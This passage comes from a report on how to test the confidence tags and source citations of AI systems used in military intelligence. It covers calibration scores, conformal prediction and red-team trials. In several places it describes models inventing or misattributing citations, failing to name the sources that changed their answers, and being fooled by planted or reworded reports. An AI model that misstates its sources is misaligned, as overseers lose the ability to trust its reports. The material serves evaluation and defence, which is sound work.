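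In one version of the method, software combines the groups' predictions for each token. If the top-ranked token is not far enough ahead of the second, the system uses the model's prediction from the question alone. This is reasonable for general knowledge, where training often supplies the right answer. For the position of a mobile battery, it would replace a disagreement between sources with a guess, so a military version should abstain instead and show the analyst each group's answer.

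## Testing whether stated confidence matches outcomes

Any test of confidence tags needs claims whose truth is now known. Suppose an AI system has given a confidence tag to the claim "there is an air-defence battery here" at each of ten sites, and ground troops later reach all ten.

| Site | Tag | Battery there? | Squared error | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
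| 2 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 90% | No | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 60% | No | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Average | 56% | 5 of 10 | 0.212 | 0.63 |

The Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

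Here p is the tag as a number from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect system scores 0, and one that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the average of the last column, which lists −ln of the probability the tag gave to what was actually there. Lower is better for both scores. Under either one, a system does best on average by stating its true probability, and confidence training relies on this.

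The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If the system had tagged Site 4 at 100%, its squared error would have risen from 0.81 to 1, but its log penalty would have become infinite, and so would the average for all ten sites. The log score's harsh penalty is attractive when false certainty can kill an aircrew, but it also means that a single wrongly recorded outcome can ruin a year's average.

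A calibration curve plots the share of claims that proved true against the confidence tag, and perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. Here the 90% tags were right 75% of the time, the 60% tags 50% and the 20% tags 25%. Expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of claims at each point: (4 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.10.

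That figure depends on how the tester groups the claims. With all ten in one group, the average tag is 56% and half the claims are true, so the error falls to 0.06 because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Small groups can inflate the error instead. The share of true claims in a group of four can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so even a perfect system would show a gap of at least ten points on four claims tagged 90%.

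Discrimination, as measured by AUROC, depends only on the order of the tags, not their size. The ten sites give 25 pairs, each with one true and one false claim. The true claim has the higher tag in 15 pairs and the same tag in seven. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 18.5 / 25 = 0.74.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

A second system that always states the base rate would tag all ten sites at 50%. Its calibration error would be zero, compared with 0.10 for the first system, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

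The Brier score catches this because it combines calibration with discrimination. *Foresight Arena* (2026) sets out the standard way to separate them, which dates from 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all claims that are true. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's share of true claims and b. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between each group's tag and its share of true claims. The first system gets 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.012 = 0.212, and the second gets 0.25 − 0 + 0 = 0.25. The first system is better even though its calibration is worse, so a buyer whose contract specified only a low calibration error could choose the second system, which is useless.

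Raw Brier scores can also be misleading. If only 5% of sites held batteries, a system that tagged every site 5% would score 0.0475, far better than 0.212, even though its tags wouldn't help distinguish sites with batteries from sites without them. The Brier skill score corrects for this by measuring the improvement over always stating the base rate. For the system that scored 0.212, always stating the base rate would score 0.25, so the skill score is 1 − 0.212 / 0.25, or about 15%.

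### How many claims a test needs

Reed's *Uncertainty Quantification* proposes that all military data carry numerical uncertainty as metadata, and gives an example of a rule based on it. Software that identifies a space vehicle with more than 95% certainty may update the official catalogue automatically. Between 75% and 95%, it must look for matching signals intelligence or ask a human.

Such a rule needs evidence that a 95% tag really means 95%. Suppose the software is right only 90% of the time, so that it makes twice as many mistakes as its tags imply. The number of resolved claims that a tester needs in order to notice is

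n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

The square roots measure how much single results vary at each rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of rejecting an accurate 95% tag to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching the overstated one. Among 150 claims, an accurate tag should produce seven or eight false ones and the overstated tag 15, so a tester could reject the tag if 13 or more claims are false. Because claims come in whole numbers, this rule catches the overstated tag about 75% of the time, slightly less than the formula's 80%.

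| Tag | True rate | Resolved claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | about 45 |
| 95% | 90% | about 150 |
| 95% | 94% | about 3,100 |
| 80% | 75% | about 420 |
| 99% | 98% | about 790 |

Overconfident software can easily pass a small test. With 20 claims and the same 5% limit on false alarms, the software that is right 90% of the time passes about 87% of the time. A commander who wants proof should therefore require evidence, at 95% confidence, that the software is right at least 95% of the time. That takes 59 claims with no mistakes, or 93 with one.

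All these figures hold only if the claims are independent. Suppose 150 claims come in groups of five, each group from one informant or intercepted conversation, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The claims then carry only as much information as 150 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 50 independent ones. The provenance graph shows which claims share a source.

Running several AI models on the same claims doesn't make up for the shortage. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. On events after the Claude models' training data ended, the correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.62. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four leading systems made similar predictions, although their calibration differed sharply.

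### Why resolved military claims are scarce and unrepresentative

Nobody visits most suspected sites, so most claims never get a clear answer. Others get one years later, or in a file the testers aren't cleared to read. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li et al.) points out that the right answer to some questions about an ongoing war is "not yet" rather than "no". This biases early tests. If the claim is that an enemy will attack by the end of June, an attack in March proves it true, but nothing can prove it false until June is over. A tester who scores the settled claims in April will therefore see too many that came true.

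Commanders also influence which claims anyone checks. Suppose a system tags 100 sites as 80% likely to hold a battery, and 80 of them do. Commanders strike the 40 sites where other evidence also suggests a battery, and 38 of those hold one. Nobody visits the other 60 sites, 42 of which hold one. A tester who sees only the strikes will conclude that the 80% tags are right 95% of the time. Raising all such tags to 95% would make them far too high for the unvisited sites, where only 70% hold a battery.

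Random checks correct this. If aircraft inspect ten of the 60 neglected sites, chosen at random, each result represents six sites. Finding batteries at seven of the ten would give an estimate of (38 + 6 × 7) / 100, the correct 80%. The sample should also include sites with low tags, because otherwise a battery at a site tagged 5% may be counted only if it fires.

The recorded outcomes can be wrong too. If the imagery team that identified a launcher also confirms its destruction, it may mistake an inflatable decoy for a real launcher both times, and the identification will be recorded as correct. Staged exercises avoid that problem because the organisers know which launchers are real, but they can't show how often a real enemy uses decoys.

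### What human analysts have achieved

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides the main human benchmark. It covers forecasts by 15 analysts who worked on the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions of their reports, the analysts assigned forecasts probabilities from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

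The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 1,943 were unconditional forecasts with a number. Experts from outside the division could settle the outcome clearly for about 80% of those. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 remained, with these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.074 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 |
| Discrimination | 0.182 |
| Miscalibration | 0.016 |
| AUROC | 0.94 |
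| Forecasts on the right side of 50% | 94% |

A forecaster who always stated the base rate would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' skill score was about 69%. Their stated probabilities were typically 12.7 percentage points from perfect calibration, mostly because they were underconfident. Events they called 75% likely tended to happen more often than that. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy, perhaps because analysts answer to sceptical readers and managers.

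Mandel and Barnes then tried correcting the forecasts with a formula that amounts to

corrected odds = (original odds)^2.2

This adjustment turns 75% into 92% and cut the typical gap from 12.7 to 4.2 points. The gain was measured on the same forecasts used to choose the exponent, so it would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. A simpler version, which moved each forecast to another point on the unit's own scale, did almost as well, with a gap of 4.6 points. But it turned every 90% into 100%, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if even one of those forecasts is wrong, so a military version should stop short of certainty.

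Leaving out ambiguous outcomes doesn't seem to explain the good results, since giving them partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated probability words into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found very good calibration, with underconfidence. It found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. But these were strategic forecasts by specialists who had time to consult colleagues, so they are weak evidence of how well someone can judge in ten minutes whether a picture shows a launcher or a decoy.

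The Canadian study was possible because the analysts stated their probabilities as numbers. When reports contain no numbers, a tester has to ask readers what probability they think the text implies. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on an American study that did this, notes that the readers' answers correlated strongly with their own forecasts, so the test may be measuring the readers' accuracy rather than the reports'.

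### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, in September 2026. Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The spring test, with 99 questions, was also too small to show which group forecast better, since its 95% interval runs from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

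ForecastBench, another ongoing comparison, supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes parity, partly because Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten AI systems by a large margin, but results from the two 2026 seasons have made that argument out of date.

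A more serious objection for military use is that many of these questions come with a market price that a system can copy, while no such price exists for a question about a battery at Site K. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 ForecastBench forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, tested models on 265 Polymarket questions that traders considered undecided, with the market price hidden from the models. They trained a small open-weight model to search for evidence and rewarded it according to the Brier score. It scored 0.254 (lower is better), ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and three other commercial models. All five did worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The market price scored 0.189. Newer models may do better.

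Training reduced the small model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, the lowest of the models compared. Part of the remaining error is probably due to chance, because Afifi and colleagues divided the forecasts into ten groups of about 26, and with groups that small even a perfectly calibrated system would show an error of roughly 0.05 to 0.08.

Other published calibration figures need careful reading. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.12, and the others ranged from 0.28 to 0.40. GPT-5.2 was the worst calibrated, and events it rated about 96% likely happened only 34% of the time.

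But the prompt asked each model first for a yes-or-no answer and then for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% for only one question in 300, although 60% of the outcomes were "no". It probably reported confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. Another of Nel's tables supports this, because GPT-5.2's chosen answers were right about 72% of the time when it stated more than 90%. On this reading, it was still overconfident, but by about 24 points instead of 62. Before testing a confidence tag, testers have to make sure that the model's number refers to the claim they are scoring.

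Testing a system on past events can also make it look better than it is. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, saved what four search services returned for 150 unresolved questions, then repeated the searches once the answers were known. Despite date filters, the new results practically gave away the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. To test a model on old cases, a military service therefore needs a copy of the information available to the system at the time.

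Every model that Tao and colleagues tested on the saved evidence did worse than the market. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between models. A calibration test therefore applies to the whole system, including its search service, and a unit that changes that service should test again.

### Conformal prediction

A service that doesn't trust a model's probabilities at all can still use conformal prediction to get a guarantee. The method gives a set of possible answers, wide enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate. For example, if a model divides its probability between "battery", "decoys" and "nothing" at each site, the service could require the set to contain the truth 90% of the time.

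1. The service collects 99 past sites where it knows the truth.
2. For each one, software calculates an error score: 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer.
3. Software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new site, software keeps every answer whose error score would be at most 0.85, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

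With the earlier figures for Site K (44% battery, 52% decoys and 4% nothing), the set is "battery or decoys". The general rule for n past cases is to take the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

The guarantee depends on how the new site's error score ranks among the old ones. If the new site is the same kind of case as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, but a bad model produces larger sets, and a set that lists every possible answer is as useless as a tag that always states the base rate.

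The 90% is also an average. If 80% of sites are fixed and 20% are mobile, sets that contain the truth at 97.5% of fixed sites but only 60% of mobile ones still have an overall rate of 90%. That overall figure would badly mislead a planner who mostly deals with mobile batteries.

### When the enemy changes behaviour

The rank argument fails if new cases differ from old ones, and an enemy has good reason to make them differ. Suppose the enemy starts using a new kind of decoy at 30% of sites, and the model gives "decoys" so little probability there that the set includes the truth only 20% of the time. If the sets still include the truth 90% of the time elsewhere, overall coverage falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. An enemy who discovers which arrangements the model gets wrong can use them every time, and coverage could then fall to zero.

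If only the mix of cases has changed, statisticians can restore the guarantee by weighting past cases to match the new mix. For example, if mobile sites rise from 20% to 60% of cases, the coverage figures above imply that overall coverage drops from 90% to 75%. Counting each past mobile site three times and each fixed site half a time before choosing the threshold brings it back to about 90%. This doesn't work if pictures that once showed a battery now show a decoy, because the method assumes that the same picture is still as likely to show a real battery as it was before.

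Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no such assumption. It adjusts the miss rate that the software aims for after every resolved case:

new setting = old setting + 0.05 × (0.10 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set omitted the truth and 0 if it didn't. Starting from 10%, one miss lowers the setting to 5.5%, which makes the next sets wider. Nine successes then return it to 10%. Over T cases, the actual miss rate stays within 19/T of the 10% target, even if an enemy chooses every case. The rate can therefore be off by up to 19 percentage points after 100 cases, but only about 2 after 1,000.

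This recovers a long-run average, but the method learns only from resolved cases, so it reacts late when outcomes take months to arrive. It may also meet that average by giving answers as broad as "battery, decoys or nothing" for long periods. An enemy can also behave predictably in 95 unimportant cases and deceive in the five that matter without changing the average.

A sudden run of misses is still a useful warning. If the sets are expected to miss 10% of the time, five or more misses in ten independent cases would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time. After such a run, the service should stop relying on the sets until it understands what has changed.

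### Recalibrating by theatre, sensor and source

A service that knows how its tags go wrong can correct them. Platt scaling, a common method, fits two numbers to past results:

corrected odds = c × (original odds)^a

Setting a below 1 moves overconfident tags towards 50%. With a = 0.5 and c = 1, for example, a 90% tag becomes 75%. Changing c raises or lowers all the tags together, to allow for a different base rate. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports that this method improved the bots' average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system built by Bridgewater AIA Labs that also uses statistical correction to counter biases in language models.

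A single correction to a model's stated confidence may be wrong for every theatre and source type. A model could be overconfident about radar contacts and underconfident about photographs, and the two faults would partly cancel out in the combined figures. Theatre matters because enemies differ in how often they use decoys, and source type matters because a planted post and a failing sensor cause different errors.

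But each division of the data leaves fewer claims in each group. Three theatres, four sensors and three source types make 36 combinations, so checking a 95% tag with 150 claims in each would take 5,400 independent resolved claims. The Canadian unit produced 1,514 usable forecasts in almost seven years. That would average about 42 per combination, spread across every tag from 0% to 100%.

Partial pooling is a reasonable compromise. Suppose 90% tags prove right 85% of the time overall, but only six times out of ten in a new theatre. Software can treat the overall record as if it were, say, 20 extra cases:

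(6 + 20 × 0.85) / (10 + 20) = 77%

As local results accumulate, they outweigh the overall record. The formula should add few extra cases if theatres have differed a lot in the past. Pooling can also hide a deception that exists only in one theatre. Four failures in ten may be the first sign of it, but the formula treats them partly as chance, so analysts should see the local count beside the pooled figure.

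Old results also lose value as the enemy adapts, so a service has to choose between a large sample that is out of date and a recent one that is too small. Mandel and Barnes warn against borrowing corrections from another organisation or basing them on small sets of forecasts. They add that readers may already have learned to adjust for a source's habits. A commander who is used to reading 90% as 75% will lower a figure that the software has already lowered, unless the provenance tag records the correction.

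## Testing provenance tags and resistance to deception

To test calibration, testers need claims whose truth is known, but they can check much of a provenance tag with only the documents it cites. They need to find out whether each cited source exists and supports the claim, and whether the system's conclusion depended on it.

A tag can pass one of these checks and fail the next. An AI summary might say there are two launchers at Site K and cite a real image report that gives no number. Or the report might support the sentence, but the model would have written the same sentence from the transcript alone.

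### Whether the source exists

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that AI systems gave as citations. When an address didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, ten models and research agents invented 3% to 13% of their addresses. The archive misses some pages, so a few of those addresses may have been real. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

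Two agents that search in many steps invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models that run a simpler search. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking addresses, dead links fell from 5–16% of citations to under 1%. In an early trial, a smaller model called the tool but kept proposing addresses it had rejected. A military system should therefore leave this check to ordinary software, which can block any citation whose identifier is missing from the log of documents the model received.

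### Whether it supports the claim

Testers usually measure citation support in two ways. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Suppose a summary of Site K has ten sentences that need a source and 12 citations. If nine citations support their sentences, precision is 75%. If seven sentences have full support, recall is 70%. Testers need both figures, because a system that cites only its safest sentence could score 100% on precision and 10% on recall.

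*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored research reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. A reader who opens a few links to check that they look relevant will therefore miss most of the errors.

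The support figures measure precision and may be too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the scoring software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. The AI judge also failed any claim it was unsure about.

More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls (searches and similar steps) rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and were on topic. A unit should therefore test a system at the search depth it will use.

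If several programs handle a claim in turn, a score for the finished report doesn't show which one introduced an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method that samples sentences from each program's output and scores them separately.

### Whether the conclusion depended on it

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, points out that a model can name a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on. Checking the source's text can't reveal this, so testers need the removal test described earlier.

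In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) turned this into a scoring rule. They gave a model a question and a piece of information pointing to a particular answer, then asked the question four more times without the information. If the model gave that answer with the information but at most once in the four reruns, they counted the information as influential. If the model didn't give that answer with the information, or still gave it in at least three reruns, they counted the information as not influential. They left out the remaining cases, in which the model repeated the answer in exactly two reruns.

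Each model also had to state what it had relied on. The score was

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential items it named + share of other items it did not name)

A model that answers at random scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 when the information was a user's suggestion. Nine of them named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it had changed the answer, but also in 65% of the cases where it hadn't, so its score was only 0.53.

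A model's own account of its sources is therefore weak evidence, though training can improve it. After training on the results of such reruns, the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting its reliance on tool outputs, falling from 0.72 to 0.53. A service would need to train on every kind of source its system reads.

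Removing one document at a time can miss a detail that two documents share. The provenance graph lets software remove everything derived from the same origin at once, such as the transcript and the post at Site K.

### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can check confidence tags the same way, by altering one feature of the reports, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the tag moves in the right direction. The table starts from the image and the intercept with no chance of staging, which gave 89%.

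| Change | Correct result at Site K | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the intercept | Falls to 67% | Confidence doesn't fall, or the tag still lists the intercept |
| Lower the speaker's chance of being reliable from 60% to 20%, with the same words | Falls to 75% | Confidence doesn't fall |
| Add a reworded copy of the intercept | Stays at 89% | Confidence rises, or the tag shows no link between the two |
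| Add an independent report with a likelihood ratio of 3 | Rises to 96% | Confidence doesn't rise, or the tag marks the report as a copy |
| Make the image older | Falls, by more for a mobile target | Confidence doesn't fall, or the tag shows the wrong date |

A model's answers vary between runs, so testers should run each version several times and compare averages. They can score the size of an error by comparing the copy with the independent report:

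copy credit = change in log odds from the copy / change in log odds from an equally strong independent report

The correct score is 0, and a system that treats the copy as an independent report scores 1. If the copy raises confidence from 89% to 94% and the independent report raises it from 89% to 96%, the system scores about 0.6.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records and left the reports unchanged. GPT-6 Sol switched to the other source every time, and Claude Opus 4.7's choices shifted by 33 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B's choices didn't shift at all, although it named the better source 99.5% of the time when asked. Asking a model which source is more reliable therefore doesn't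 test whether it uses that information when choosing between them.

Switching every time is correct here because nothing else distinguishes the two reports, but the tag should still be below 100%. If one source is right seven times in eight and the other is no better than chance, the tag should be about 88%.

Testers should also try labelling a source as no more accurate than chance. On a question with four options, a hint from a source that is right with probability r has a likelihood ratio of 3r/(1 − r). At r = 25% the ratio is 1, so the hint carries no information. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Qwen and Gemma models moved towards the hint even at 25% and below. Some models do respond to the stated reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a wrong answer 1.3% of the time when its source was described in the prompt as 20% reliable, and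 58.6% of the time when the source was described as 90% reliable.

Testers should also run a version of the label swap in which only the document's own text says it comes from a trusted source. This should not change the model's confidence, but *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models weigh evidence differently depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing authenticates the claim.

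*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how four models judged claims about invented people. Going from one report to three identical reprints under different outlets' names raised the share of lies that Llama 3.2 accepted from 6% to 71%, and the share that phi4 accepted from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the lies after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise, from 64% to 76%, was small enough to be chance.

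A note saying that the reprints were all one wire story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the lies to zero but made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. When the three reports used different wording, even Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every lie, and a note saying that they were rewrites of one story reduced its acceptance only to 36%. Testing with only word-for-word copies would therefore make some systems look safer than they are.

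**Independent reports.** A system could pass every copy test by ignoring all reports after the first, so testers must also check that it gives weight to real corroboration. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a grading system that correctly left the grade unchanged in eight cases where corroboration shouldn't count, such as two reports with the same upstream source, and raised it when the sources were separate.

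Many real reports are only partly independent of each other. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a medical example, in which several distinct publications draw on the same clinical trial. A military equivalent would be three analysts who each write up images from the same satellite pass. A fault in the images would affect all three reports, while one analyst's mistake would affect only that analyst's report.

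Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built cases of this kind for which they could calculate the correct probability. Each case had two sources with three reports each, and each report was right 65% of the time. They varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source. The table shows how many independent reports would provide as much evidence as three agreeing reports from one source.

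| Correlation | Correct value | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct values almost exactly at the two middle levels. The prompt told every model how the reports depended on each other, so the test only measures whether a model can use a provenance tag it is given.

Shao and colleagues also told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This helped Haiku when the reports were complete copies but hurt it when they were independent. Opus followed the instruction perfectly when the reports were independent, but its answers got worse because the rule discarded good evidence. Measuring only how well the models obeyed would have missed this decline.

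**Older reports.** To test whether a system takes a report's age into account, testers have to vary an event's date independently of its position in the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did. Changing which event came later shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 99.8 points, while changing the order of the text shifted them by 0.2. For Qwen3.5-27B, the shifts were 52 and 44 points. A tester who always put the newest report last could have concluded that Qwen was relying on dates when it was partly relying on text order.

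### Exercises with known truth

Those tests show whether a tag changes in the right direction. To find out whether a system resists a whole deception, testers need cases where they know what was real and what an adversary planted.

Synthetic scenarios are the quickest to make. A program selects whether Site K holds a battery, decoys or nothing, then generates reports about the site, including mistaken and copied ones. Because the tester sets every probability, each case has a correct confidence tag as well as a correct answer.

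The usual criticism of invented cases is that they are too easy, because real reports are longer and messier and nobody labels their origins so clearly. This limits what passing the test can prove, but a failure is still informative, since a system that counts a copied report twice in a simple case is unlikely to do better in a complicated one. Testers can also give the same cases to experienced analysts and discard those that everyone solves.

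Declassified deceptions are more realistic. In 1944, for example, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to make Germany expect the main invasion near Calais rather than in Normandy. Historians know which reports were planted and which ones German intelligence believed. But a language model has probably been trained on many accounts of the operation, so it could give the right answer from memory.

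Removing the names helps only partly. Li and colleagues also gave models the opening of each of their military scenarios and checked whether the models continued it with the historical record. They added a statistical test for memorised text, but it requires a model's token probabilities, so they could run it only on open models. As a further safeguard, testers can write a second version of the scenario in which the army near Calais is real and the evidence differs accordingly. A model that answers "deception" both times is probably remembering the history instead of weighing the reports.

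In a field trial, a service can place real and inflatable launchers at randomly chosen sites, record which is which, and let its satellites, drones and analysts work as usual. Pictures from the web are a poor substitute. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tested recognition software on 303 pictures of camouflaged military vehicles, but most were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle was still clearly visible. The software had to identify the type of vehicle, whereas an analyst looking at a satellite image may first have to find it.

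*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cyber security experiment in which networks were seeded with false secrets to mislead an attacking AI agent. In 110 valid runs, the agent reported a planted value as genuine 30 times, and seven times it recorded one but questioned it. In five runs, it called one item a decoy or trap but still reported a planted value as real. Noticing one fake evidently didn't make the agent re-examine the rest. Graders should therefore score every planted item separately and not give a report full marks just for containing the word "decoy".

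### A team that knows the system

A human team that knows exactly how the system sets its tags should also try to mislead it. An article in The Cipher Brief recommends testing national security AI with poisoned documents, invented citations and instructions hidden in text. To test confidence tags, the team also needs a precise goal, such as getting a false claim tagged above 80%, and limits on which channels it may use and how many reports it may plant.

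The experiments by Metales and colleagues show why knowledge of the system matters. Their text-matching software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. They built a second detector, which checks whether a report adds any new names to an earlier one. With both detectors removing duplicates, phi4 accepted 9% of lies in copied articles and 14% in reworded ones, down from about 60%. But when the rewriter also invented new details, phi4 accepted 34%. Sources that coordinate on a lie without copying each other remain an unsolved problem.

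The exercise also needs cases without deception, because a system that gave every claim 20% confidence would never be fooled by a decoy but would miss every real battery. Testers should report how often the system gives true claims low confidence, as well as how often the red team fools it. The red team shouldn't include anyone who built the defences.

If a red team fails to deceive the model in all 30 independent attempts, the team's true success rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the kinds of deception the team tried, and an enemy may think of others.

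No number of trials can remove that objection, but testers can weaken it. They can state each result with its budget, for example "resisted two planted reports on one channel", so nobody takes it as general immunity. They can bring in a team that hasn't seen the earlier attempts. They can also check the arithmetic for deceptions nobody has staged. At Site K, with a 30% chance of staging, no tag based only on channels the enemy controls should exceed about 45%. A system that gives 89% there has failed, even if no team has fooled it.

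A military buyer would have to assemble most of this from separate pieces. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, found only one paper that directly measured hallucination in a system built for open-source intelligence. None of the papers it reviewed proposed a complete process combining fact-checking, provenance tracking and detection of hostile content.

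### Who judges the reports

Software can score a probability or look up an identifier, but a person has to judge whether a written report describes its sources properly. ODNI's auditors score American reports against the standards in ICD 203. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested whether different people using a simplified version of the auditors' rating scale give the same scores.

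In their first experiment, 41 postgraduate students scored 27 reports on reasoning problems, with three students to a report. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.29. This measure is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and near 0 if their scores differ as much within a report as between reports. In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on scores for a practice report. Agreement on ten reports then reached 0.61, and the correlation with experienced evaluators' scores rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

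The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. The 95% interval for the second agreement figure runs from −0.10 to 0.89. The team had also chosen the reports on which raters agreed least the first time, and agreement on such reports would probably have risen somewhat on a second try without any training. The figures describe the combined scores of three raters, and a single rater remained unreliable even after the practice session. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that no one should audit a report alone.

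After the practice, the students agreed more about how well reports expressed uncertainty, but they still disagreed substantially about how well the reports described their sources, which is the criterion closest to a provenance tag. Professional auditors have much more training than these students, and ODNI has two of them score each report before a third checks the result. But an audit of provenance would probably be more consistent if it asked narrower questions, such as whether each endnote leads to the original document.

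AI judges also seem to do best on narrow questions. Zhou, Sang and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to decide whether a statement named a particular source, and its answers matched those of two human annotators on every item where the annotators agreed. That doesn't show that it could judge the quality of a whole intelligence report. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) sets out a harder test, comparing veteran security practitioners with an AI judge that rates whole reports on five-point scales using fixed criteria.

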